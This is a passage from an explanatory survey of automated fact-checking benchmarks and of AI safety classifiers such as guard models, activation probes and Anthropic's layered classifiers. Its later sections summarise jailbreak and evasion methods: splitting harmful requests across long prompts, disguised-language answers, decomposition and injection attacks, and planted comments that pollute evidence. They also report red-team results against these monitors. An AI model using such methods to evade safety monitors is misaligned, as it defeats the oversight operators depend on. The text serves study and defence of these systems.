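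Hybrid search runs both and merges the two rankings. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a common merging method called reciprocal-rank fusion. Usually, a passage at rank r in a list gets 1/(60 + r) points, and its points from both lists are added together. A passage that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or about 0.032, so it ranks above one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other, which gets 1/61, or about 0.016. A slower model can then reorder the best candidates by reading each one together with the claim.

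The choice of query also affects whether a search finds the evidence. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, compared several kinds of query on the same 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 claims, compared with 9 for questions written by a model and 16 for questions written by human annotators. For the claim about the mayor, a person would probably ask who owns the ferry company and look for a company register, while a search for the claim's own words is more likely to return news about the mayor.

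### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Developers train and test these systems on claims that people have already checked. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known collection. Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and rewrote them into 185,445 claims, some true and some false. Each example contains a claim, a label (supported, refuted or not enough information) and, for the first two labels, the Wikipedia sentences that justify the label.

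FEVER is large and tidy, but its claims are artificial and weren't written to deceive anyone. *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a similar Chinese dataset, cites research finding that 87% of FEVER's claims can be checked with a single Wikipedia page.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. An example in this dataset contains much more:

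- the claim, reworded so that it makes sense by itself
- who made it, who published it, when, and which place it concerns
- questions that a fact-checker would ask, with answers and links to their sources
- one of the four verdicts in the table above
- a written explanation of how the answers lead to the verdict.

For example, the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed in November 2020 that the United States had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. The answers give emissions of 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, which supports the claim. But another answer gives an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018, and the verdict is "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking".

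To test whether the evidence was sufficient, Schlichtkrull and colleagues showed the questions and answers to a second annotator who had not seen the original fact-check. If this person reached a different verdict, new annotators repeated the process, and if they disagreed too, the team discarded the claim. When other annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even trained people with plenty of time disagree about a fair number of real claims, which limits how well any system can score.

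### A verdict counts only with its evidence

Journalists mostly investigate claims that look false, so 62% of the claims in AVeriTeC's original test set are refuted. A system could get all of those right by always answering "refuted", without checking anything. AVeriTeC's main score therefore counts a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence.

The first public contest on the dataset took place in 2024. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report that the best of 21 entries scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline. To save teams the cost of web searches, the organisers supplied a collection of documents for each claim. They later found that some collections contained journalists' fact-checks of the claims the systems were supposed to check.

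The 2024 contest measured evidence by its word overlap with the annotators' questions and answers. This penalised good evidence that took a different route. To show that South Africans drink a lot by African standards, one annotator might cite the country's rank among 53 African countries, and another the litres drunk per person. The two answers share few words. For the 2025 contest, Akhtar and colleagues had a language model break the annotators' evidence into single facts and check how many of them the system's evidence supported:

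evidence recall = reference facts supported by the system's evidence / all reference facts.

A correct verdict counted only if recall, the share of facts in the reference evidence that the system's evidence supported, was above 0.5. For example, if the reference evidence contains four facts and the system's evidence supports three, recall is 0.75 and a correct verdict earns a point. If it supports only one, recall is 0.25 and even a correct verdict earns nothing.

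The 2025 winner scored 33.2%, against 20.2% for the baseline. The claims were new, the evidence measure was different, and every system had to run on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory and take no more than a minute per claim on average, so the result does not mean that fact-checking systems had become worse since 2024.

*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second in the contest. A language model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, and the system uses that article as its search query. Other models summarise the ten best documents, turn the summaries into questions and answers, and give a verdict. On the development set, a set of claims used for tuning, 69% of the verdicts were correct. The official score, which also required evidence, was 27%, so a low score does not mean that most of the verdicts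 were wrong. When people rated a sample of the evidence that the contest's systems had found, they judged 79% of it mostly or very relevant, but said that 41% covered little or none of the annotators' reference evidence. Some of the low scores are therefore probably due to good evidence that the annotators had not used.

Retrieved evidence improves verdicts. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports the accuracy of verdicts alone on the development set, where 61% of claims are refuted. GPT-4o without retrieved evidence was right 53% of the time, which is worse than always answering "refuted". The 2024 winner used the same model with retrieved evidence and was right 72% of the time.

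In 2025, no system scored above 10% on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", and several systems got every claim of one or both kinds wrong. These verdicts are rare in the dataset, so ignoring them barely lowers a system's contest score, but they matter more for a system that checks claims a chatbot has made up. The 2026 contest used claims that combine text and images, and its winner scored 55% (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*). That score can't be compared with the earlier ones because the claims and scoring rules are different.

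### Errors after the evidence has arrived

A fact-checking system can fail to find the evidence, or find it and draw the wrong conclusion, and a contest score does not distinguish the two. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues published a study that does, using 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a follow-up to FEVER with claims written to fool automatic systems. For each claim, they recorded which passages the search returned, which of those reached the judge, the judge's answer, and the system's final answer. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a small open-weight model with 9 billion parameters.

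Search was easy at first because each document store held only evidence that the annotators had selected, at most 52 passages. A single hybrid search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still gave the wrong final answer on 78 of the 293 claims, and the judge had all the evidence for 56 of those.

The system's most common error was to answer "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened 34 times, and the evidence was complete in 33 of those cases. In 15 of the 33, the judge itself did not reach a verdict. It required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, given a passage calling a film science fiction, it did not conclude that the film was not horror. When evidence showed that a story came from a satirical website, the judge answered that this did not settle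 whether the event had happened.

In the other 18 cases, the judge reached a verdict, but the system replaced it with "not enough information". It did this whenever validation rules found that the judge's answer was inconsistent or did not rest on a cited passage. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and correctly explained that the claim was false, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The rules detected the contradiction but could only withdraw the verdict. Using the judge's assessment of the passages instead would have given the right answer in all five cases of this kind.

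Another rule required extra proof for claims that report what somebody said. It identified these claims by words such as "declared" and "states", so it also stopped the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states". The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct answers from 71 to 65 out of 100, while always answering "refuted" would get 66.

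A clumsy word list is easy to repair, but the judge models' tendency to abstain may be harder to fix. When ten models judged the same sets of passages, between 17 and 82 of the 215 decisive claims ended up as "not enough information" for each model, including claims whose verdicts the rules withdrew. The smallest model had the fewest. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in this comparison was complete, so some abstentions may have been justified.

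### What happened with full-sized stores

The team then ran the same claims against realistic collections: a copy of Wikipedia with 20.8 million passages for the two FEVER datasets, and about 73,000 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

| Claims from | Small stores, one search | Full stores, one search | Full stores, search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
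| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 51.6% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

On Wikipedia, the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information", where the number of correct answers fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. The system was right on 101 of the 128 claims with a definite answer, the same number as before, so evidence being harder to find explains little of the loss. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store had contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. All of Wikipedia contains plenty of related material, and the judge took it as proof for or against the claims. Some of those verdicts may be right and the labels wrong, because FEVER's annotators could have missed a relevant page, but nobody has checked.

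The AVeriTeC results point to a search problem. Only six claims reached the judge with all the web pages that the annotators had cited, and for most claims the store lacked at least one cited page. But even on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the store, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13.

More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. One method asked the model after each search whether a fact was still missing. Another planned a list of questions in advance. The most ambitious, an agent, chose its own searches and what to read, using eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. The agent's gains and losses in the table are small enough to be due to chance. Rerunning the single search changed 32 of the 293 verdicts, even though the judge received almost identical input. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below the single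 search, and the uncertainty range ruled out a gain of more than about two points. The method that asked about missing facts gained one to four points in one rerun, far less than the system had lost.

A stronger model might cope better with a large store. Niwa and colleagues compared giving a model the right web page with giving it excerpts from up to ten pages, including the right one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did almost as well with the excerpts as with the right page alone, while four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did clearly worse. But even when given only the deciding passage, the two commercial models averaged an F1 of only about 0.75 to 0.78 across the three verdicts. Better models seem to help more with sorting through search results than with judging what a passage proves.

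### What a check costs

Generating a false article takes far fewer resources than checking it. In September 2026, Huang, Wu and colleagues measured the difference in *VEX-Bench*. They used seven prompting methods to ask seven language models for misleading articles on 60 topics, such as health and finance. Half of the 5,880 tasks called for an invented article and half for a distorted version of a real one. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the usable articles with web searches.

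Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Nearly all of this variation came from the cost of writing, since checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. Web searches made up about two thirds of the cost of checking.

At this price, checking a million outputs would cost nearly $180,000, far more than running a fine-tuned encoder over them. Human checking is even more expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for review by three professional annotators, or roughly $85 for a typical chatbot answer. An operator can therefore afford to check only a small selection of texts and has to choose them by a cheaper method.

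Huang and colleagues also studied that choice by scoring each article from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: how many checkable claims it makes, how much harm it could do if people believed it, how authoritative its sources look, how closely it resembles real journalism, and how much effort it would take to check. The combined VEX score is the average of these multiplied by how often the model complied and produced a usable article. A low score can therefore mean that a model refused, rather than that its articles were easy to check.

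All five scores describe how an article looks at first reading. A language model, GPT-5.2, assigned them without searching for anything, so even the "effort" score is an estimate rather than a measurement. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions to match its scores to those of two people who had scored 100 articles under the same conditions, and the resulting agreement was acceptable to good. The checking agent more often found too little evidence to decide when the effort score was higher, which gives that score some outside support.

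The score for authoritative sources was almost unrelated to the share of claims that the agent could support. Invented articles often named real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside experts and contacts who do not exist. A moderator who picks articles because they look important and well sourced can therefore use most of the checking budget on invented articles designed to look that way. Looking up the people quoted might be a quick first test.

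### Claims that are too new

Sometimes a claim appears before any evidence about it. If the chatbot had written about the Marlow Bridge an hour after the bridge closed, a search would have found only older pages, which describe the bridge as open. The right verdict would be "not enough evidence", but a judge could easily take the old pages as a refutation.

AVeriTeC imitates this situation by allowing only evidence from before the claim. It can still include some later evidence, because annotators who could not find a claim's date used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later.

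Facts can also change after a correct check. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions had answers that could change over time, for instance because of a new regulation or company policy. They therefore dated every label and gave the models the date. This changed the results significantly for three of the six models, in some cases for the worse, and made little difference to the others. A system that stores old verdicts to save money also needs to store their dates.

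A new falsehood about an old subject is also hard to check, because nobody has yet had a reason to refute it. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos give the example of a claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. A search for vaccines that harm sharks finds little. The checker has to know the argument behind the claim and investigate that instead. In this case, the argument is that making the vaccines requires a chemical from sharks. Journalists can often trace a rumour back to such an argument, but there may be none if a chatbot made the claim up.

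### Misleading text made of true statements

The claim about ferry accidents in the Eastford paragraph is accurate but misleading. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict exists partly for such claims, but systems rarely use it correctly. In the human check of the 2025 contest, people read the evidence that a system had found and gave some claims this verdict. The systems had labelled 65% of those claims as refuted and had given only 6% the fourth verdict.

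Whole articles can mislead in the same way. When the models in VEX-Bench distorted real articles, four of the seven prompting methods produced versions in which 72% to 83% of the claims were still supported, compared with about 96% in the original articles. A system that checks one claim at a time would approve most of such a text, and it would miss omissions because they leave no claim to check. Huang and colleagues conclude that the subtlest distortions can be spotted only by comparing the text with the original article. A platform that receives the text seldom knows which article it was based on.

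### Polluted evidence

An attacker can make a fact-checking system less reliable by adding to the material it searches. In *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on detectors of fake news, rumours, hate speech and sarcasm that use the comments under a post as evidence about it. They had a small language model write comments that made a malicious post look normal or supported its story, which reduced the detectors' performance by as much as 14.4%. When they combined several kinds of evidence pollution, the accuracy of encoder-based detectors fell by 21.8%.

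Three defences have been tried against planted comments. One filters out comments that seem machine-written. Another divides the comments into groups, runs the detector on each group and takes a majority vote, so that a few planted comments have less influence. The most successful repeatedly retrains the detector on mistakes that experts have corrected, which requires a steady supply of expert labels and has no obvious end point.

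An operator who expects manipulation could also simply leave comments out of these detectors' input, since genuine comments improved BERT's accuracy by only 0.78% on average. A system that checks facts against the web, however, needs its sources. An invented article that names real institutions could turn up in its search results and support a later invented article.

Niwa and colleagues guarded against unreliable pages by accepting evidence only from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, mostly those of Japanese public bodies, news organisations and companies. An attacker would have to get a false story onto one of these sites for it to count as evidence. The restriction also leaves some claims unsettled. The annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims, although nearly every claim had candidate pages from the approved sites, about nine on average. A list like this may also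 exclude an eyewitness account or a small local website, which can be the only source on an event that has just happened.

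## How can one classifier check for many kinds of harm?

Hate-speech detectors and fact-checking systems each look for one kind of harm. A company that runs a chatbot also has to catch scams, threats, malware and encouragement to self-harm. Many companies use a guard model instead of a separate detector for each harm.

A guard model usually reads the user's prompt, the chatbot's response and a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with a short definition of each. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", and often the category too. Most guard models can also check a prompt alone, before the chatbot responds.

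### How a language model gives a verdict

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To make a classifier out of one, developers put the taxonomy and the conversation into a template that ends where the verdict belongs. They then fine-tune the model on labelled conversations until the right verdict is the most likely next token. The operator can let the model write its verdict, or read off the two probabilities and calculate a score:

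score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

If a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This equals the logistic function applied to the model's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe", so a guard model's final calculation is the same as that of an encoder that detects hate speech.

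Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that Alibaba released in 2025, has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies forbid and others allow. Operators can count this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In the tests in *Iris Content Guard*, the 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 6.4% of safe responses in strict mode, and its F1 score implies a recall of about 71%. In loose mode, it wrongly flagged 1.7%, but its recall was about 50%.

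Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the score is close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to adjust the model's strictness by moving the threshold. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that the Iris team prompted with its policy, had almost the same F1 on requests as the team's own guard model. But when each model could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and the Iris model caught 78.6%. At a limit of 10%, they caught 87.3% and 88.6%. DeepSeek's ordinary verdicts flagged 8.6% of safe requests, which is within the 10% limit. Meeting the 5% limit required a higher threshold, in a range near 1 where many harmful and harmless requests had similar scores.

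### From Llama Guard to current models

Meta introduced this kind of classifier in 2023 with Llama Guard. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports that Meta fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a taxonomy of six categories. The training set had about 14,000 examples, compared with 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

Newer models differ mainly in how much they write. The guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, covers 28 categories. Its first token gives the verdict, and that token's probability serves as the score. The model uses extra compute to write an explanation only when the operator wants one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before every verdict and takes its policy from the operator's prompt.

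Iris Content Guard, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, gives text a separate score for each of 14 harm categories, so the same text can count as both fraud and a privacy violation. Its developers took a language model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with 14 outputs for requests and 14 for responses, one for each category. They also removed the last 14 of the model's 32 layers, because simple classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless text better at layer 18 than at the final layer.

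A guard model can recognise that a text is harmful and still put it in the wrong category. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several guard models sort prompts into nine risk categories. gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 62%, YuFeng-XGuard-8B 53%, and PolyGuard-8B, a multilingual guard model, only 17%. All three scored at least 87% when they only had to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The category matters if it decides what happens next, for example if a self-harm flag brings up a crisis helpline.

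Detection rates also vary by category. While flagging at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 88.3% of harmful requests about grooming and other coercive control, but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. An operator who cares most about one kind of harm should check the rate for that category, since it can be lower than the overall rate.

### An independent comparison

Most published figures about guard models come from their developers. Wu and colleagues, who work at a Saudi university and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 open guard models on the same English and Chinese texts. They took harmful prompts from the S-Eval collection and harmless ones from real chatbot conversations. Four language models, two of them altered so that they no longer refused, answered the prompts. Three other models labeled 45% of the 5,000 responses harmful by majority vote. The table shows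 F1 for some of the guard models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 87.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4% | 83.6% |
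| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3% | 86.1% |

A program that flagged every response would score 62%, about as much as Llama Guard 4 and more than Google's ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 4's errors are mostly harmful content it misses, while ShieldGemma's are mostly safe content it flags. Model size explains little of the difference in performance, since the smallest Qwen3Guard did far better than Llama Guard 4, which has 20 times as many parameters.

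On responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B best balanced catching harmful content against flagging safe content. It caught 89.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B caught 90.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. If only 0.1% of a chatbot's responses were harmful, fewer than one in 150 of YuFeng-XGuard's flags would be correct at these error rates. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags than this test, in which many of the safe responses were refusals or cautious answers to harmful prompts. YuFeng-XGuard had an advantage because S-Eval supplied its taxonomy and much of its training data.

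Some chatbots write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. The 18 models did worse at judging reasoning than final answers, with an average F1 of 66% compared with 71%.

Other tests rank the same models differently. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged at most about 10% of harmless cases. Llama Guard 4 then caught 83% of the harmful "decomposition" cases, and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. Decomposition usually means splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. On harmful "injection" cases, which usually involve hiding instructions in material a model reads, Llama Guard 4 caught 49% and Qwen3Guard caught 24%.

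Part of the reversal probably comes from the thresholds. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing guard model, used the models' ordinary verdicts, and Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful responses, against 82.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Llama Guard 4 may score harmful texts higher than harmless ones but have a default threshold that is too lenient.

A classifier's performance also depends on the subject. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that the smallest ShieldGemma model blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of harmless ones. Wu and colleagues had reported an F1 of 49% for the same model on prompts.

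### Small encoders

A guard model with 8 billion parameters adds a noticeable delay and cost to every answer, so some developers have gone back to encoders. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. The model puts the names of all the possible labels in front of the text, with a special token before each name. It processes the labels and text together, so by the last layer each special token's vector reflects how well its label fits the text. A small network then turns each vector into a score. This lets the model check for 14 harm categories, 11 kinds of jailbreak and overall safety in one pass, without generating any text.

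Opir, a family of encoders built by Stepanov and Smechov, works in a similar way. Its taxonomy has 996 labels on three levels. The smallest version, Opir-edge, uses an encoder with 32 million parameters and only classifies content as safe or unsafe.

Both teams compared their models with Qwen3Guard-8B, which makes it a convenient yardstick. The times are for a text of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Tested by | Average F1 | Qwen3Guard-8B, same tests | Time | Qwen3Guard-8B, same tests |
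|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | Zaratiana and colleagues | 0.827 | 0.841 | 73 ms | 486 ms |
| GLiGuard | Stepanov and Smechov | 0.691 | 0.746 | 29 ms | 91 ms |
| Opir-multitask-large | Stepanov and Smechov | 0.805 | 0.746 | 26 ms | 91 ms |
| Opir-edge | Stepanov and Smechov | 0.624 | 0.746 | 9 ms | 91 ms |

The encoders are clearly faster, but how much faster depends on how efficiently the larger model is run. Stepanov and Smechov ran Qwen3Guard on vLLM, software for serving language models efficiently, and it took less than a fifth of the time that Zaratiana and colleagues had measured. GLiGuard's speed advantage shrinks from nearly seven times to about three.

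The accuracy figures call for more caution. GLiGuard's average on responses depends heavily on one of its four test sets, SafeRLHF, where it beat Qwen3Guard by 14 points. On the other three, it trailed by an average of 6.5 points. When Stepanov and Smechov tested both models on SafeRLHF responses, Qwen3Guard scored slightly higher. GLiGuard did worst on XSTest, which includes harmless requests containing alarming words, and GLiGuard's developers say they still need to make it less sensitive to such words.

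Opir's training data included parts of Aegis 2 and WildGuard, two collections that also supplied four of the twelve tests, and this overlap raised its average. Without those four tests, Opir-multitask-large averages 0.76, still above Qwen3Guard's 0.71 but below the 0.79 of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron Safety Guard, which had tied with Opir on all twelve.

GLiGuard classifies a response as unsafe if it labels the response unsafe overall or assigns it any harm category. Adding the category rule raised F1 by 2.1 points on one set of responses and lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three, leaving the average unchanged. Each extra category can catch more harm but can also add false alarms. If 14 categories each independently flagged 1% of harmless texts, the classifier would flag 13% of them. Real categories overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but operators still have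 to consider the combined false-alarm rate when setting thresholds.

### Probes

A provider can save even more by reusing the chatbot's own computation. Like an encoder, a language model calculates a vector for every token in each layer. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, which it normally discards after use. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. Researchers first used probes to study what information a model's layers contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes, and later used them as safety monitors.

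The simplest kind is a linear probe. If a is the vector of activations at token t, the probe calculates

z = w · a + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled conversations. The logistic function then turns z into a probability, as in a hate-speech detector. But here the protected model itself has produced the vector, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

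A probe gives a score at every token, so it can stop a response midway. But one odd token could then block a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average z over the latest 16 tokens:

average z at token t = (z at t + z at t − 1 + … + z at t − 15) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens have a z of −4 and one has a z of 8. That one token alone would give a probability above 0.999. The average over all 16 tokens is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04, so the answer continues. In live use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaces the window, because the running average needs only one stored number. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives a different rule for one of the guard models it tests. That model flags a text after one score of at least 0.91 or three in a row of at least 0.86.

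Training a probe is also difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^z, using the averaged z. Tokens that look harmless then add almost nothing to the total error, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both answers. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so it is penalised heavily.

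The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 conversations from people trying to jailbreak its models. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless science questions.

Researchers disagree about how well probes work on their own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says they are known to be less accurate than a separate language model. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports an average F1 of 0.873 on eight sets of responses, compared with 0.860 for Qwen3Guard-8B, while adding less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the model. However, SingProbe uses a small attention network that reads three layers, rather than a linear probe, and its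 developers trained it partly on the training portions of public safety benchmarks. It flagged only 0.01% of responses to five sets of harmless questions, but most of the questions covered school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which are easy to tell from harmful requests.

Probes also suit fewer operators than other classifiers do. Each probe works with only one model, so Ant Group had to adapt SingProbe separately to 29 open models. A social network that receives only the finished text would have to run that text through a language model to get activations, and would lose most of the compute that a probe saves.

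### Judging the response together with the prompt

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but needed 23.7% more computing power. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, combined a probe with a guard model.

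Further tests showed that attackers could exploit the separation. Some scattered a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking prompt. Others got the model to answer in disguised language, so that the response looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt. These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another, though a cleverer disguise might reduce it less.

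Anthropic's answer was the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and uses it as context to check the response as the model generates it. A substitute word in the response is much easier to understand alongside the prompt that introduced it. However, the exchange classifier had to be fairly large, and it cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

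To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes on only the suspicious exchanges. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe makes the first check and an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the second. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final z = 0.55 × probe z + 0.45 × classifier z.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final z is −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44. So a classifier score that strongly indicates harmless text can outweigh a probe score that moderately indicates harm.

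Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works because they tend to make different mistakes. On the stored jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than those of another separate classifier did. The probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than a pair of separate classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same conversations it used to compare them, which makes all the pairs look slightly better than they are.

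The table compares four designs. Costs are relative to the separate classifiers.

| Design | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
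| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic reports a 40-fold cut in cost relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs. Relative to the separate classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Some of the saving comes from newer models and better engineering, which alone cut the exchange classifier's cost to a third in the third design. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

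With the probe, the system needs much less compute, but it does not refuse less. The two middle designs refuse less of the live traffic than the final one, and the separate classifiers refuse only 0.073%, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the 2025 system.

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each design, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers looked for a single method, or jailbreak, that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if, on more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Other language models graded the detail.

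The red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, but none that worked on all eight questions. At the rate for the separate classifiers, that many queries would have produced about four serious jailbreaks. Even at that rate, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time, assuming each query had the same small chance of success. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 serious jailbreaks, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. All three read the prompt and response together, so the results are better evidence for that change than for the final design's advantage over the two before it. The comparison is also imperfect because the questions, payments and protected models changed between rounds.

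Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who they are. The paid red-teamers also found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme succeeded with automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a similar expert attack on the final system.

The low refusal rate and the red-team results both come from a classifier for one narrow group of harms, which few ordinary conversations touch on. Other harms may be harder to separate from legitimate use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* points out that in cybersecurity, legitimate defence and forbidden attacks often differ very little, so it is hard to catch most misuse without also blocking the people who protect computer systems.

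## Why must the harm be defined before a detector can be built?

Nearly all of these classifiers learn the boundary between harmless and harmful text from labelled examples. If the annotators have only a vague definition of the harm, they will label similar texts differently, and the classifier will learn a mixture of their opinions.

Suppose a platform asks annotators to mark "unacceptable" posts about immigration and does not explain the word. For one common kind of post, 60% of the labels come back as harmful and 40% as harmless. A classifier that cannot tell these posts apart gives them all the same probability p. Its average cross-entropy loss on them is

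L = −[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)],

which is lowest at p = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 the platform flags every post of this kind, and with a threshold of 0.7 it flags none. Nobody has decided whether such posts break the rules. The engineer who set the threshold, perhaps only to reduce the moderators' workload, has settled the question by accident.

The test results are just as hard to interpret. If the test labels split the same way, a classifier that treats these posts alike can match at most 60% of the labels. Without a written rule, nobody can tell whether the mismatches are the classifier's mistakes or the annotators'.

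Even careful labelling can produce a classifier that separates harmful from harmless text in a way nobody intended. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a case at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. The toxicity model did well on its test set, and the team audited the raters' labels, but users still found that it flagged harmless comments containing words for identity groups. A second audit showed that raters had labelled most of the training comments containing these words as toxic. Each label may have been correct, but the words themselves raised the score, as "gay" did in the hate-speech detectors. With a written rule that merely mentioning a group is harmless, the team would have known which harmless examples were missing, though the rule alone would not have fixed the model.

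### Three definitions and one borderline post

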